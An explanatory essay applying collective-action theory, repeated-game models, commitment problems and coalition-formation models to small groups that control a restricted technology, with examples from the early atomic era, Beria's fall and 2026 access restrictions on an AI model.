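# Rivalry and Defection Within Small Groups That Control a Powerful Restricted Technology

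## What it means for a small group to hold a restricted technology, and how such groups break up

A restricted technology is one that a few people, companies or states, called its holders, possess and keep from everyone else. The atomic bomb was one in the 1940s, when the United States, Britain and Canada cooperated on it. Some of the most capable AI models also became restricted in 2026, at least for a time. Holders have good reasons to stay together, since they can share costs and secrets and keep an advantage over outsiders, but they also have reason to worry about each other, because a member who gains sole control may no longer need the rest.

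Small groups with great power often split, sometimes violently, even though the best-known theory of group size suggests that they should manage well. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argued that small groups further their common interests more effectively than large ones. In 1953, for example, the handful of men who had taken over the Soviet Union from Stalin turned on one of their own, Lavrenti Beria. Stalin had earlier put Beria in charge of the atomic bomb project, according to a biographical note from the University of Maryland. *Soviet Paper Details 1953 Arrest of Beria*, in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Nikita Khrushchev ordered the arrest and that Beria was executed that December after a secret six-day trial.

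### Olson's argument and its limits

Olson was writing about collective goods, which benefit every member of a group once anyone provides them. A member gains by paying the full cost alone whenever their share of the good's total value to the group is greater than that cost. Suppose a good is worth 100 to the group and costs 20. In a group of four with equal shares, each member receives 25, so any of them would gain by paying for it alone. In a group of ten, each receives 10, so nobody would.

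Somewhat larger groups can still succeed if each member notices whether the others are contributing, but Olson considered the outcome indeterminate. A member who stops contributing may provoke the others into stopping too, and fear of that may or may not keep everyone contributing. Very large groups fail unless somebody coerces or separately rewards the members, and they also cost more to organise. Even small groups tend to provide less of the good than would suit them best, and the largest member carries a disproportionate share of the burden while the smaller ones wait for it to contribute. Olson thought this could help explain why large countries seemed to bear a disproportionate share of the costs of NATO and the United Nations.

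Later work has challenged the claim about size. Oliver and Marwell, in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* (1988), showed that it clearly holds only when the cost of a good rises in proportion to the number of people sharing it. A bridge costs the same however many people cross it, and for goods like that a larger group is more likely to contain someone willing to pay. If one person in a hundred is willing, a group of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of including such a person, a group of 100 about a 60 percent chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one. Esteban and Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox* (2001), modelled groups that lobby against each other for a prize and found that larger groups do better, even when members must divide the prize, provided the cost of lobbying rises at least as steeply as the square of the effort.

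Experiments also give little reason to expect a group to cooperate just because it is small. *Group size effect on cooperation in one-shot social dilemmas* (2014) describes conflicting results and cites a meta-analysis by Zelmer of 27 experiments in which players chose how much to pay into a common pool. Contributions rose moderately with group size, though the effect was statistically significant only at the 10 percent level.

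Olson's book also distinguishes groups that welcome new members from groups that want fewer, a less famous idea that is more useful for thinking about holders. A lobby seeking a tax cut is inclusive, because another member helps with the work and takes nothing away from the rest. Firms keeping a price high are exclusive, because the market will buy only so much at that price and each firm's sales leave less for the others. The same firms can be inclusive when they lobby and exclusive when they sell.

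Holders of a restricted technology often have reasons both to welcome partners and to exclude them. While they are building it, another partner's scientists and raw materials are welcome. But the advantage the technology gives over others is much more like a cartel price, and is worth most to a member who shares it with nobody. Olson expected members of small exclusive groups to watch one another for attempts to drive them out. He also noted that such a group usually needs everyone's participation, since one firm that undercuts the price can capture most of the benefit. That gives any holdout a lot of bargaining power. Secrecy plausibly works the same way, because one member who sells the technology can undo the restraint of all the others.

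Unlike a firm in Olson's cartel, which cannot stop another from selling at the high price, a strong holder of a technology can often withhold it from a weak one by keeping back designs or switching off access. This makes the puzzle smaller than it first looks. Having few members may help a group build something, but it does little to protect them from each other.

### Who the holders are, and how they fall out

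Groups of holders exist at four levels, and the main practical difference between them is who, if anyone, can enforce the terms.

No court can force allied states to keep their agreements. The United States was reluctant to let British scientists join its wartime atomic project until the Quebec Agreement of August 1943, as Brown describes in *U.S.-UK Nuclear Cooperation After 50 Years*, and that agreement depended on both governments' willingness to honour it. Leaders within a state, such as Beria and Khrushchev, have courts and police available, but the leaders themselves may control them. By contrast, people within a project, such as the scientists and engineers in a weapons laboratory, answer to an employer that can dismiss them and a government that can prosecute them.

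The remaining level is companies and governments, where the enforcer is itself a member of the group. In June 2026 the US government blocked access to Mythos 5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, over national security concerns, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Authorizes Limited Access to Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026). About two weeks later it allowed release to more than 100 "trusted" American organisations, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Mythos 5 was then a restricted model, meaning one that its developer or a government makes available only to selected organisations. By 1 July the White House had cleared the model after a cybersecurity review and access had resumed, according to Ticong's *White House Clears Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 After Cyber Review* (2026).

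At any of these levels, a group can come apart through defection, which means a member breaking the group's terms for its own gain. It can also come apart through exclusion, in which stronger members cut a weaker one off from the technology or from decisions about it. The main possibilities, with an example of each, are:

- Exclusion. After the US order of June 2026, the EU's cybersecurity agency ENISA lost its access to Mythos while some early testers, including Cisco, kept theirs, according to Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*.
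- Leaving to build a rival version. Britain started its own atomic production programme after the Second World War, as the State Department official Arneson recorded in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.
- Leaking or selling. President Roosevelt knew by September 1943 that Soviet espionage had penetrated the American bomb project, according to the International Churchill Society (2013).
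- Removal of a member by force. Khrushchev and his colleagues arrested Beria.

A group can also survive bitter rivalry. Britain and the United States quarrelled for more than two years over what information Washington owed London. In January 1948, by Arneson's account, they kept their joint policy committee going under a new arrangement. The British programme is therefore a mild example of leaving, since Britain built its own plants but kept its seat on the committee.

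These outcomes require different amounts of power. Members can exclude a partner only if they can manage without it. Building a rival version takes money, skilled people and materials, so only some members can credibly threaten to do it. A leak may need only one person with access. Arresting a colleague requires control of armed men, or at least confidence that they will not intervene.

Members of a group may disagree about whether an act is exclusion or defection. In November 1945, President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation". Truman later insisted that this covered basic science but not the design of plants, while the British thought they were entitled to more. The two sides therefore disagreed about whether the Americans were breaking the terms.

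### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

The standard starting point for thinking about defection is a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher studied at the RAND Corporation in 1950. The mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners who must each decide, in separate cells, whether to confess. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* (1997, revised 2025) sets out the general form. Each player either cooperates or defects, without knowing what the other has chosen, and four payoffs are possible:

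- T, the temptation, for defecting while the other cooperates
- R, the reward, when both cooperate
- P, the punishment, when both defect
- S, the sucker's payoff, for cooperating while the other defects

The game is a prisoner's dilemma if T > R > P > S. With the common values T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, two holders deciding whether to keep a promise of secrecy would face the following payoffs, with A's first in each cell.

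| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A defects | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A gets 5 by defecting and only 3 by cooperating. If B defects, A gets 1 by defecting and nothing by cooperating. Defection is better for A in both cases, so it is A's dominant strategy, and the same reasoning applies to B. Both therefore defect and receive 1 each, although each would have received 3 if both had cooperated. Neither can do better by changing course alone, which makes this outcome a Nash equilibrium. The argument does not require malice or misunderstanding, and A does not need to know B's payoffs.

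The game leaves out at least three things that matter for holders. One is that allies usually expect to deal with each other again. A member can therefore punish cheating later, which can make cooperation worthwhile even for selfish members.

The dilemma also leaves out unequal power. A and B can have different payoffs, as long as each still ranks the four outcomes in the order the dilemma requires, but both have the same two moves. A much stronger holder might be able to expel the other, arrest them or carry on alone, and the game allows none of these moves.

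Finally, a defection may win a prize that ends the game. Suppose A and B expect to play ten more rounds. Steady cooperation would earn A 30 points, while cheating at once and then suffering nine rounds of mutual defection would earn 14, so the threat of punishment gives A a reason to cooperate. Now suppose that a successful defection would leave A in sole control and B unable to retaliate, and that A values this outcome at 50 points. A then does better by cheating, and B's threat no longer deters A because the later rounds would never happen. Whether a technology offers such a prize is a factual question, and it may be the most important one for holders.

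### What the different kinds of evidence can show

Small changes to the assumptions of a model like this one can matter a lot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a version in which either player can also opt out, and both then receive a payoff between P and R. If that payoff is 2, a player who expects the other to defect does better by staying away, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium, while mutual avoidance is. This looks more like partners drifting apart than betraying each other. We can't tell from the algebra alone which version better describes a real alliance.

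Experiments can isolate causes because the researcher changes one thing at a time, but the stakes are usually low. Even laboratory studies with relatively large payoffs rarely go beyond a few hundred dollars, according to *Split or Steal?* (van den Assem, van Dolder and Thaler, 2012). The paper therefore uses data from *Golden Balls*, a British game show in which two finalists each chose to "split" or "steal" a jackpot averaging over $20,000. If both split, they shared the money; if only one stole, that player took it all; if both stole, neither got anything. Among 574 finalists, 53 percent chose to split. The rate fell as jackpots grew, but levelled off at around 45 percent for medium and large sums.

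That is far more cooperation than the simple theory predicts, but it calls for caution because the finalists were strangers playing once on television. Cooperation was also easier than in the table above, because a finalist whose opponent stole would go home with nothing whether they split or stole. Finalists were less likely to split with an opponent who had tried to vote them off the show in an earlier round, which seems particularly relevant to small groups.

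Statistics cover many cases, but usually of a different kind. Data on cartels, alliances and juntas (small groups that rule a state jointly, without elections or courts able to bind them) can show how long groups last and which features go along with breakdown. But a cheated cartel member loses profits, while a holder may lose independence or life. Olson's evidence has a similar problem. He cited research by John James, who found that in a large bank, the subgroups that took action averaged 6.5 members, against 14 for those that did not. This is some evidence about committees, but much weaker evidence about people who have reason to fear each other.

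Histories cover the right kind of case, but such cases are few, and secrecy distorts the record. According to the International Churchill Society, the US Congress did not learn of the 1943 atomic agreement with Britain until 1947. The CIA's *The Purge of L. P. Beria* (1953) begins with what Moscow Radio and the Soviet press had announced about Beria's fall. The minutes of the Central Committee meeting that followed his fall, available in Seventeen Moments in Soviet History's *Beria is Condemned* (1953), include complaints that he had appointed and removed officials without permission. The complaints may well be true, but they came from people who had just defeated Beria, and he was not there to answer them.

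## Models of why members cannot trust promises to share power

Members who expect to deal with each other again can deter cheating by threatening to punish it, if they are patient enough, and game theorists have worked out how patient they need to be. They have also found situations in which patience does not help, and some of these seem to closely resemble sharing a powerful technology.

### When the threat of punishment is enough

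The models measure patience with a discount factor, δ, which is the weight a member gives to the next period relative to the present one, on a scale from 0 to 1. With one-year periods and a δ of 0.9, a member treats 10 points next year as worth 9 points today, and 10 points the year after as worth 8.1.

Suppose A and B play the prisoner's dilemma again and again, with no fixed end. Both cooperate until somebody defects, and then defect for ever, a strategy known as grim trigger. With T, R and P standing for temptation, reward and punishment as before, A can compare two streams of points:

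- Cooperating for ever earns R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1−δ).
- Defecting now earns T once and P in every later period, which adds up to T + δP/(1−δ).

A cooperates if R/(1−δ) is at least T + δP/(1−δ). Multiplying both sides by (1−δ) and rearranging gives the condition

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, the discount factor must be at least 2/4, or 0.5. *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, teaching notes hosted by Northwestern University's mathematics department, reaches the same figure using payoffs of 3, 2 and 1. If T rises to 20, the threshold becomes 17/19, or about 0.89. Partners must therefore be much more patient to sustain cooperation when a technology makes a single betrayal more profitable.

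Doubts about the group's future have the same effect as impatience, so fear of a break-up can help to cause one. Suppose a member normally values next year's benefits at 0.95 of this year's, but thinks there is a 10 percent chance that the partnership will dissolve first and provide no further benefits. The member's effective discount factor is then 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855, which is enough when T is 5 but not when T is 20.

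The threat also fails if everyone knows when the last round is. Nobody can punish a defection in round ten of ten, so both players defect then, whatever has happened before. Cooperating in round nine therefore earns no reward, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

Even very patient members may fail to cooperate. Permanent mutual defection is an equilibrium at any discount factor, because neither player gains by cooperating alone. We can use the threshold to work out when cooperation is possible, but we need experiments with human subjects to see how often people cooperate.

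### A prize that ends the game

This assumes that the victim of a defection can still retaliate. If defection instead gives A sole control, worth 50 points as in the earlier example, A cooperates only if the value of cooperation, 3/(1−δ), is at least 50. That requires δ to be at least 0.94.

That may understate the problem, since the benefits of sole control would probably continue. Suppose sole control gives A 5 points in every period from now on. An attempt to seize it succeeds with probability s, and a failed attempt leaves both players with the mutual-defection payoff of 1 point per period. The attempt is then worth 5s + (1 − s) per period on average, against 3 for cooperating, so A should try whenever the chance of success is better than even. The discount factor does not affect this comparison, because the benefits of sole control last as long as the cooperation it replaces. Harsher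 punishment still helps a little, since A would need a chance of success above 60 percent if a failed attempt left it with nothing.

The political scientist Fearon, in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), makes a similar point with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but both prefer living in peace to an open gunfight. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other not to shoot, and repeating the game does not help, because a player who has been killed cannot retaliate.

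Fearon also gives a condition under which this sort of danger rules out a stable peace. It depends on the gap between a side's chance of winning if it attacks first and its chance if the other side does. If this gap is larger than the two sides' combined costs of fighting, measured as a share of what is at stake, one of them will always gain by attacking. For example, if whoever attacks first wins 80 percent of the time, the gap is 60 percentage points (80 minus 20), so peace requires combined costs of at least 60 percent of what is at stake.

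Fearon doubts that this explains many wars by itself. European leaders in July 1914 apparently thought that striking first gave a huge advantage, but they did not conclude that one side would want to attack whatever settlement they reached. The gunslinger story may fit a plot within a junta better than a war between great powers, because the plotters can hope to win in an evening.

### When one member is growing stronger

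Two members may have a reason to fight even if neither gains by moving first. Fearon's model of preventive war shows how this happens when power is shifting. It is an example of a commitment problem, in which a deal that everyone would prefer fails because someone will later have the power and motive to break it, and nobody can enforce it.

In a simple model, two members share a prize worth 1 in every period. They can divide it peacefully or fight once. If they fight, each loses c and the winner keeps the whole prize from then on. One member is declining and would win a fight with probability p today, but only with a lower probability q from the next period onwards. The rising member proposes a division each period and cannot commit to future ones.

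The declining member can work out what to do as follows:

1. Fighting today is worth p/(1−δ) − c.
2. From the next period on, the rising member will offer just enough to prevent a fight. Measured from that period, those offers are worth q/(1−δ) − c.
3. The rising member can try to make up for this by being generous today, but it cannot hand over more than the whole of today's prize, which is 1.
4. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 + δ[q/(1−δ) − c].

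The declining member fights if the value in step 1 is greater than the value in step 4. That simplifies to

p − δq > (1−δ) + c(1−δ)².

Let δ = 0.9, c = 1 and p = 0.6. The right-hand side is then 0.11, and the outcome depends on how far the declining member's power is about to fall.

| Chance of winning later (q) | Value of fighting today | Value of the best peace on offer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
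| 0.40 | 5.00 | 3.70 | Fight |
| 0.55 | 5.00 | 5.05 | Peace |

Fighting at q = 0.4 leaves both members worse off than a permanent 60–40 split of the prize, which is worth 10 in total. On average, the fight leaves the declining member with 5 and the rising member with 3, while the split would give them 6 and 4. But once its power has grown, the rising member could cut the other's share to 30 percent without provoking a fight. Both know this today, so the declining member has little reason to trust a promise of a permanent 60 percent.

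Whether the members can avoid a fight depends on how fast power shifts. Suppose that the declining member's chances still fall from 0.6 to 0.4, but in four steps of 0.05. The rising member can now prevent a fight by handing over 95 percent of the prize in the first period, then 90, 85 and 80 percent, and 30 percent from then on. At no point would the declining member do better by fighting. It ends up just as weak as before, but the decline is spread over enough periods for the rising member to compensate it.

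In this model, the declining side fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later. Nobody is greedy, deceived or mistaken about the balance of power, and Fearon stresses that the declining side does not need to expect an attack. This suggests that even sincere reassurances about good intentions do not address the problem. A rising member might do better to limit its new strength or transfer some of it to the other side. Fearon sees a precedent in the old European practice of "compensation", under which a state that gained territory was expected to let others make gains too.

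Sometimes what the members are bargaining over is itself a source of power. In 1939 Finland refused to cede some tiny islands that Stalin seems to have thought necessary to defend Leningrad. According to Fearon, one of the main reasons was that the Finns did not trust Stalin not to use the islands to press for more. A member asked to share a restricted technology is in a similar position, because sharing it strengthens the partner who asked.

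### How large the shift has to be

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that the same mechanism explains preventive wars, first-strike advantages and disputes over sources of power. In each case, bargaining breaks down if the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus. The surplus is the total value of the prize minus the sum of what each side could secure by fighting.

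Powell's condition is stricter than Fearon's. In the example above, the prize is worth 10. By fighting now, the declining member could secure 5 and the rising member 3, which leaves a surplus of 2. The rising member could secure 5 by fighting in the next period, which is worth 4.5 today, so the shift in its favour is 1.5. This shift is smaller than the surplus, so Powell's condition is not met, although the declining member fought in Fearon's version.

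The two results differ because Fearon lets the rising member dictate all the later terms, while Powell asks what would happen if it took only what it could get by fighting and left the rest to its partner. If the partner expects that restraint, a fall to 0.4 need not cause a fight, but a fall to 0.3 still does. So for moderate shifts, the chance of a fight depends heavily on how hard the partner expects the rising member to bargain later.

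The damage a fight would do matters at least as much. Powell also considers fights that destroy a fixed fraction of everything at stake. If the members are very patient and a fight would destroy 10 percent, a shift of more than about 11 percentage points in the chance of winning is enough to cause one. If it would destroy 25 percent, the shift has to exceed 33 points. If it would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough. The model therefore gives more reason to worry about holders who can remove each other with little destruction, perhaps by an arrest or by cutting off access, than about holders who could do so only through a ruinous war.

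Gradual concessions are also safer than sudden ones. Powell describes Fearon's earlier result about two states bargaining over territory that makes its owner stronger. If each small piece of land changes the odds of winning a war only slightly, one side gives ground step by step and they never fight. They may fight if a single piece, such as a mountain pass, changes the odds sharply. By analogy, sharing a technology is probably safer when it can be handed over in many parts than when one complete design transfers nearly all of its power at once.

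Powell's later chapter, *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, raises a doubt about the whole approach, acknowledging that the shifts in power needed to cause a fight seem very large. Members can usually offset some of a decline by spending more on their own power. The chapter also notes that outside help, such as loans or foreign aid, can ease the problem by letting the rising side pay more today than it has. These are good reasons not to expect a fight every time one partner pulls ahead, but they apply less well if a member's power comes from a technology that the others cannot buy or build quickly.

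### Suspicion when nobody has cheated

The members in these models can all see what the others are doing, but *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members cannot. Each firm sees the market price but not how much the others are producing. A low price might mean that a firm has secretly broken the agreement or just that customers are buying less. The firms therefore agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all return to ordinary competition for a fixed time, then go back to limiting production.

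In the model's equilibrium no firm ever cheats, and every firm knows that, but price wars still break out whenever demand is low enough. The firms punish low prices even though nobody has cheated, because if they ignored them, overproducing would carry no risk and each firm would start to do it. Once the others have begun to compete, a firm only loses by holding back alone.

This makes permanent punishment look less attractive. If there is a 5 percent chance of a false alarm in each period, a group that never forgives will break up after 20 periods on average, even if all its members are honest. Shorter punishments avoid a permanent breakup but deter less. With the payoffs used earlier, the calculation in *Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* implies that two periods of punishment require a discount factor of about 0.62, rather than the 0.5 needed when punishment is permanent.

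Holders of a secret technology might face a similar difficulty when outsiders suddenly catch up, because a partner may have leaked the secret or the outsiders may have worked it out themselves. The analogy with cartels is imperfect, though. A price war hurts every firm, and Green and Porter assume that the cartel cannot single out a suspect. A strong holder can often cut off just one partner, so punishing on weak evidence does the holder less harm. An outside observer should therefore be careful about treating a quarrel or an exclusion as proof that somebody defected.

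Mistakes are more dangerous when a member might be gaining power permanently. *Power Sharing and Leadership Dynamics in Authoritarian Regimes* (Svolik 2009) models a dictator who can use the position to gain power at the expense of the ruling coalition. The dictator's allies protect themselves mainly by threatening a coup. The result can be what Svolik calls a contested dictatorship, in which the allies can still credibly threaten to remove the dictator, or an established one, in which the dictator has become too strong for that.

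A coup is a crude way to police a leader whose actions are partly hidden. Suppose that a leader tries to grab power in one year out of ten. Allies see a suspicious sign, such as an unexplained dismissal, in 80 percent of the years with a power grab and 20 percent of the years without one. When the sign appears, the chance that the leader is grabbing power is only about 31 percent, so allies who staged a coup every time they saw it would usually be acting against a leader who had not tried to grab power that year. But if they wait for better evidence, their own chance of winning may fall in the meantime, as it does for the declining member in Fearon's model.

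### Courts and councils that bind a leader

Leaders need supporters to win power but are tempted not to pay them afterwards, and supporters who foresee this will not fight for them. A leader may therefore want to be easier to punish, as Myerson (2008) argues in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*.

In Myerson's model, a ruler collects an income and has to defeat challengers who turn up at random. The ruler needs "captains" for these battles but can govern without them in between. Whether the captains believe the ruler's promises depends on what happens when one of them is cheated:

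- Under an absolute ruler, the captains do not communicate, so only the victim withdraws support.
- With a weak court, all the captains hear about it and abandon the ruler when the next challenger arrives.
- With a strong court, their loss of confidence brings the ruler down at once.

In Myerson's numerical example, the ruler's income is 90 per unit of time and a challenger arrives every five units on average. An absolute ruler cannot credibly recruit anyone if rivals have more than about 12 captains, and the limit is about 16 for a ruler with a weak court. A ruler with a strong court can compete against rivals with up to 38. When every contender has a strong court, each ends up with 30 captains and pays them 75 of the 90, keeping a sixth of the income.

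A weak court fails against rivals of that size because a ruler who kept all the income and waited for the next challenger could expect about 360 in discounted terms, while paying the captains is worth at most about 109. The captains can work this out too, so they do not believe any promise to pay. With a strong court, a ruler who kept all the income would fall immediately and could expect zero instead of 360.

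This is probably the most encouraging of these results for holders. It implies that a leader can gain by giving the other members a council where they learn how each of them is treated and can act together. Private understandings between the leader and each member are much weaker, because the leader can break them one at a time.

However, everyone in the court might expect the leader to cheat, and that expectation would sustain itself. A weak court also restrains a leader less when challengers are rare, since the leader seldom needs the captains. A technology that made its holders safe from outsiders could therefore make them less able to restrain their leader. Equal sharing does not obviously solve the problem either. In Myerson's example, an oligarchy whose members divide the income equally settles on 18 captains rather than 30, because existing members have to give every newcomer a full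 share.

Myerson's court gets its power from the captains' shared expectations about what the others will do. Boix and Svolik (2009), in *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government*, put more weight on the allies' real opportunities to rebel. They agree that institutions such as legislatures and parties can help a dictator share power with allies, but only if the allies can credibly threaten to rebel. On this view, a council will not protect members who have lost the means to remove the leader, however well they coordinate.

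### Sharing power can create a challenger

An obvious response is to give the weaker members some real power of their own. Meng, Paine and Powell (2023), in *Authoritarian Power Sharing*, argue that a deal counts as sharing power only if breaking it would hurt the ruler. A well-paid post that the ruler can take away at any time only transfers some of the spoils. The same distinction seems useful for technology. A partner gains power if they can build and run the system independently, but only a benefit if the owner can switch it off.

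Strong institutions can deter a ruler from breaking a promise to share power, but where they are weak the deal may have to rest on force. Meng and colleagues call this a double-edged sword, because an ally with enough troops to defend a promised share may also have enough to overthrow the ruler. *The Threat-Enhancing Effect of Authoritarian Power Sharing* (Paine 2024) describes such a case in Chad. A 1979 agreement divided the presidency, the vice-presidency and the defence ministry among the three main warring parties and called for them to merge their armies. Before they did, the defence minister attacked the government with his own troops, and he won in 1982.

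Paine argues that a ruler who foresees this may prefer to face a revolt. Suppose, as in the shifting-power example, that the prize is worth 10 and fighting reduces each side's payoff by 1. If the ruler would win a fight today with probability 0.6, fighting is worth 5 to the ruler. Sharing power would raise the challenger's chance of winning from 0.4 to 0.7. The challenger could then insist on at least 6, leaving the ruler with no more than 4. The ruler therefore does better to refuse and fight now. Both would gain if the challenger could promise not to use the extra strength, but this time the weaker member cannot make such a promise believable.

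In Paine's model, conflict can occur even when the ruler is willing to share power. The opposition may accept a temporary payment now because it expects a better deal later, and the ruler may delay sharing it because the opposition sometimes accepts such payments. For some parameter values, both sides choose at random, and sometimes the result is a revolt.

But giving power away can also keep the peace. In an extension of the model, the ruler sometimes gets a chance to cancel the deal, and these chances come less often when the opposition is stronger. The opposition may then accept the deal only if it also gains some power. The transfer has to be large enough for the opposition to protect its share, but not so large that the opposition would rather seize the rest or that the ruler would rather fight than agree. Paine does not assume that such a level always exists, and one is presumably harder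 to find when the technology is as useful for attacking a partner as for deterring one.

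## Models of which coalitions survive their own members

In a group of three or more, some members can combine against the others, and the winners must then share power with each other. The economist Gordon Tullock argued in *Autocracy* (1987) that juntas tend to end in one-man rule. This could happen if a majority removes a minority and divides its share, a majority of the survivors does the same, and eventually the stronger of the last two removes the weaker. But members who foresee the last step might refuse to take the first, and in some models this is enough to hold a group together.

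### Riker's case for fewer partners

An older argument, the size principle that political scientist William Riker proposed in 1962, also predicts that groups will shrink, though not necessarily to one member. *Looking for "a genuine science of Politics"* (Damiani 2026) explains that the principle applies to contests in which one side wins exactly what the other loses, members can pay each other, and everyone is rational and fully informed. Riker claimed that only coalitions just large enough to win will form under these conditions. An extra partner takes a share of the winnings and leaves fewer losers to provide them.

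Damiani's *The Development of Positive Political Theory* gives a five-player example from the debate that followed. If four players combine against one, they take 20 from that player and get 5 each. If three combine against two, they take 30 and get 10 each. Three members of a winning four would therefore gain by expelling the fourth, who would go from winning 5 to losing 15.

Robert Butterworth, who devised the example, objected that the fourth player could pay to stay. By giving 6 to each of the others, that player would lose 13 instead of 15, while the others would have 11 each, more than they would get by expelling the player. Riker replied that this amounted to three players taking 33 when the rules allowed them only 30.

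McKelvey and Smith gave a better answer in 1975, which was that the player paying the bribe could propose a new group of three with two of the others. Under the bribe those three have a total of only 9 (11 + 11 − 13), but as a group they could take 30. McKelvey and Smith also proved that the size principle holds in a large class of games if no part of a coalition can do better by acting alone. Shepsle (1974), in *On the Size of Winning Coalitions*, also broadly supported Riker, but concluded that the pressures driving a coalition down to the minimum size may not keep it there.

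Riker's historical evidence was weaker, because he chose the episodes himself. One was the presidency of Andrew Jackson, who took office in 1829 at the head of a party that nearly everyone claimed to belong to. Riker interpreted Jackson's quarrels with parts of this party as an effort to shrink it to a useful size.

If Riker's size principle holds for a restricted technology, the holders will drop partners whose help they no longer need. But Riker assumed that the winners could agree on how to divide their gains and that the agreement would last. Members of a junta who have just expelled a colleague cannot be sure of this, since any of them could be expelled next.

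### A group in which nobody can promise to stop

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006), in *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies*, built a model around this danger, which they published in its final form in 2008. It works as follows:

1. Each member has a known amount of power, such as guns or loyal troops. The power of any group is the sum of its members' powers.
2. A member proposes that some smaller group should rule. If the members of that group who vote in favour hold more than half of all the power, the group removes everyone else for good.
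3. The survivors can then do the same to each other, and nobody can make a binding promise not to.
4. When no further removal can pass, the remaining members divide the prize. The simplest version divides it in proportion to their power.

Each member therefore wants to be in the final group and wants the rest of that group to be as weak as possible. Each round of removals also leaves members slightly worse off, so they do not remove anyone without a reason.

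Suppose A has power 3 and B has power 4. B holds more than half of the total, so B removes A and keeps everything. In any pair with unequal power, the stronger member does the same, however small the difference.

If C, with a power of 5, joins A and B, whose powers are 3 and 4, any two members can remove the third. But the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. A therefore refuses to side with B or C, and B refuses to side with C. No member can act alone, since even C is weaker than the other two combined. So all three stay and divide the prize in proportion to their power, with A receiving 25 percent, B 33 percent and C 42 percent.

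A group like this is a self-enforcing coalition, meaning that no subgroup could remove the other members and then remain stable itself. A, B and C are safe without needing to trust each other, because any pair that removed the third member would then be unstable. Under Riker's principle, we would instead expect two of them to form a winning coalition.

The same reasoning applies to larger groups, working up from the smallest. One person alone is always stable. A larger group is stable if it contains no stable smaller group that holds a majority of its power. If it contains several of these, the one with the least total power wins. Any two majorities have at least one member in common, and these shared members decide the outcome by backing the weaker group, where they get a larger share. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that this procedure always produces a single final group, as long as no two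 possible groups have exactly the same power.

### When strength is a disadvantage

Adding a strong fourth member, D, to the stable trio does not make D the ruler. The table shows the outcome of this and some other cases.

| Starting powers | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 5, 7.5 | 3, 4, 5 | They outweigh the fourth member and are stable without it |
| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | The strongest member could dominate any two partners, so nobody will join it |
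| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | This is the only stable trio, and it outweighs the weakest member |
| 3, 4, 5, 10, 20 | All five | No smaller stable group has a majority |

In the first case, D has a power of 7.5 and could form a stable trio with A and C, or with B and C. But C would receive only 32 percent of the prize in one trio and 30 percent in the other, compared with 42 percent in a trio with A and B. C therefore prefers the weaker partners, A and B, and the three of them remove D.

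D could do better by becoming weaker. If D publicly and permanently reduced its power to 4.9, the stable trio with the least power would be A, B and D. They would remove C instead, and D would get 41 percent of the prize rather than nothing. Acemoglu and colleagues suggest that people in this position may want to give up some of their guns. But C could do the same, and the members might then compete to disarm. Giving up power is also much harder to prove when that power is knowledge of how to build something, rather than guns that can be destroyed in front of witnesses.

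Growing stronger can be just as harmful. In another of their examples, the members have powers of 2, 10, 15, 20 and 21. The strongest ends up in a trio with 2 and 20, and receives almost half the prize. If its power rises to 40 and nothing else changes, the members with 10, 15 and 20 combine and remove it. A holder might therefore be safest with either a modest lead or more power than everyone else combined.

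The case of 2, 4, 7 and 10 also shows how much the model differs from Riker's. The weakest majority is the members with 2 and 10, who together have 12 of the 23 units of power. But the member with 2 would not survive that partnership and refuses to join it. The final group has 21 of the 23 units, far more than it needs to win.

In the five-member case, the member with 20 cannot rule alone because the others have 22 between them. Nobody will join that member in a purge, because the member with 20 could dominate any smaller group. The others can't safely remove the member with 20 either, because the members with 3, 4 and 5 would then turn on the one with 10. But if any of the four weaker members dies, the member with 20 outweighs the rest and rules alone. If the member with 20 dies, the members with 3, 4 and 5 remove the one with 10, which Acemoglu and colleagues use to illustrate Beria's fall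 after Stalin's death. They chose the numbers to fit the story, so the match is not evidence that the model is right.

### Why one more or one fewer member breaks a stable group

Under majority rule, adding or removing one member always makes a stable group unstable. When a newcomer joins, the old members can safely remove it if together they outweigh it. If the newcomer outweighs them, it can rule alone.

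In this model, a stable group becomes unstable if it loses one member. Suppose the remaining members still formed a stable group. If they outweighed the member who left, they could have removed that member at the start. If they did not, that member could have removed them. In either case, the original group could not have been stable. For the same reason, two stable groups cannot merge into a stable one, since the stronger could remove the weaker.

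A newcomer can displace an existing member. If A, B and C admit someone with a power of 2, the newcomer can form a stable trio with A and B. That trio removes C because its total power of 9 is less than that of any other stable trio with a majority. Any newcomer with a power between 1 and 5 displaces C in the same way. A newcomer with less than 1 is too weak to make any trio stable, so the original three remove it. The strongest holder in a group may therefore have good reason to oppose a new partner who looks harmless.

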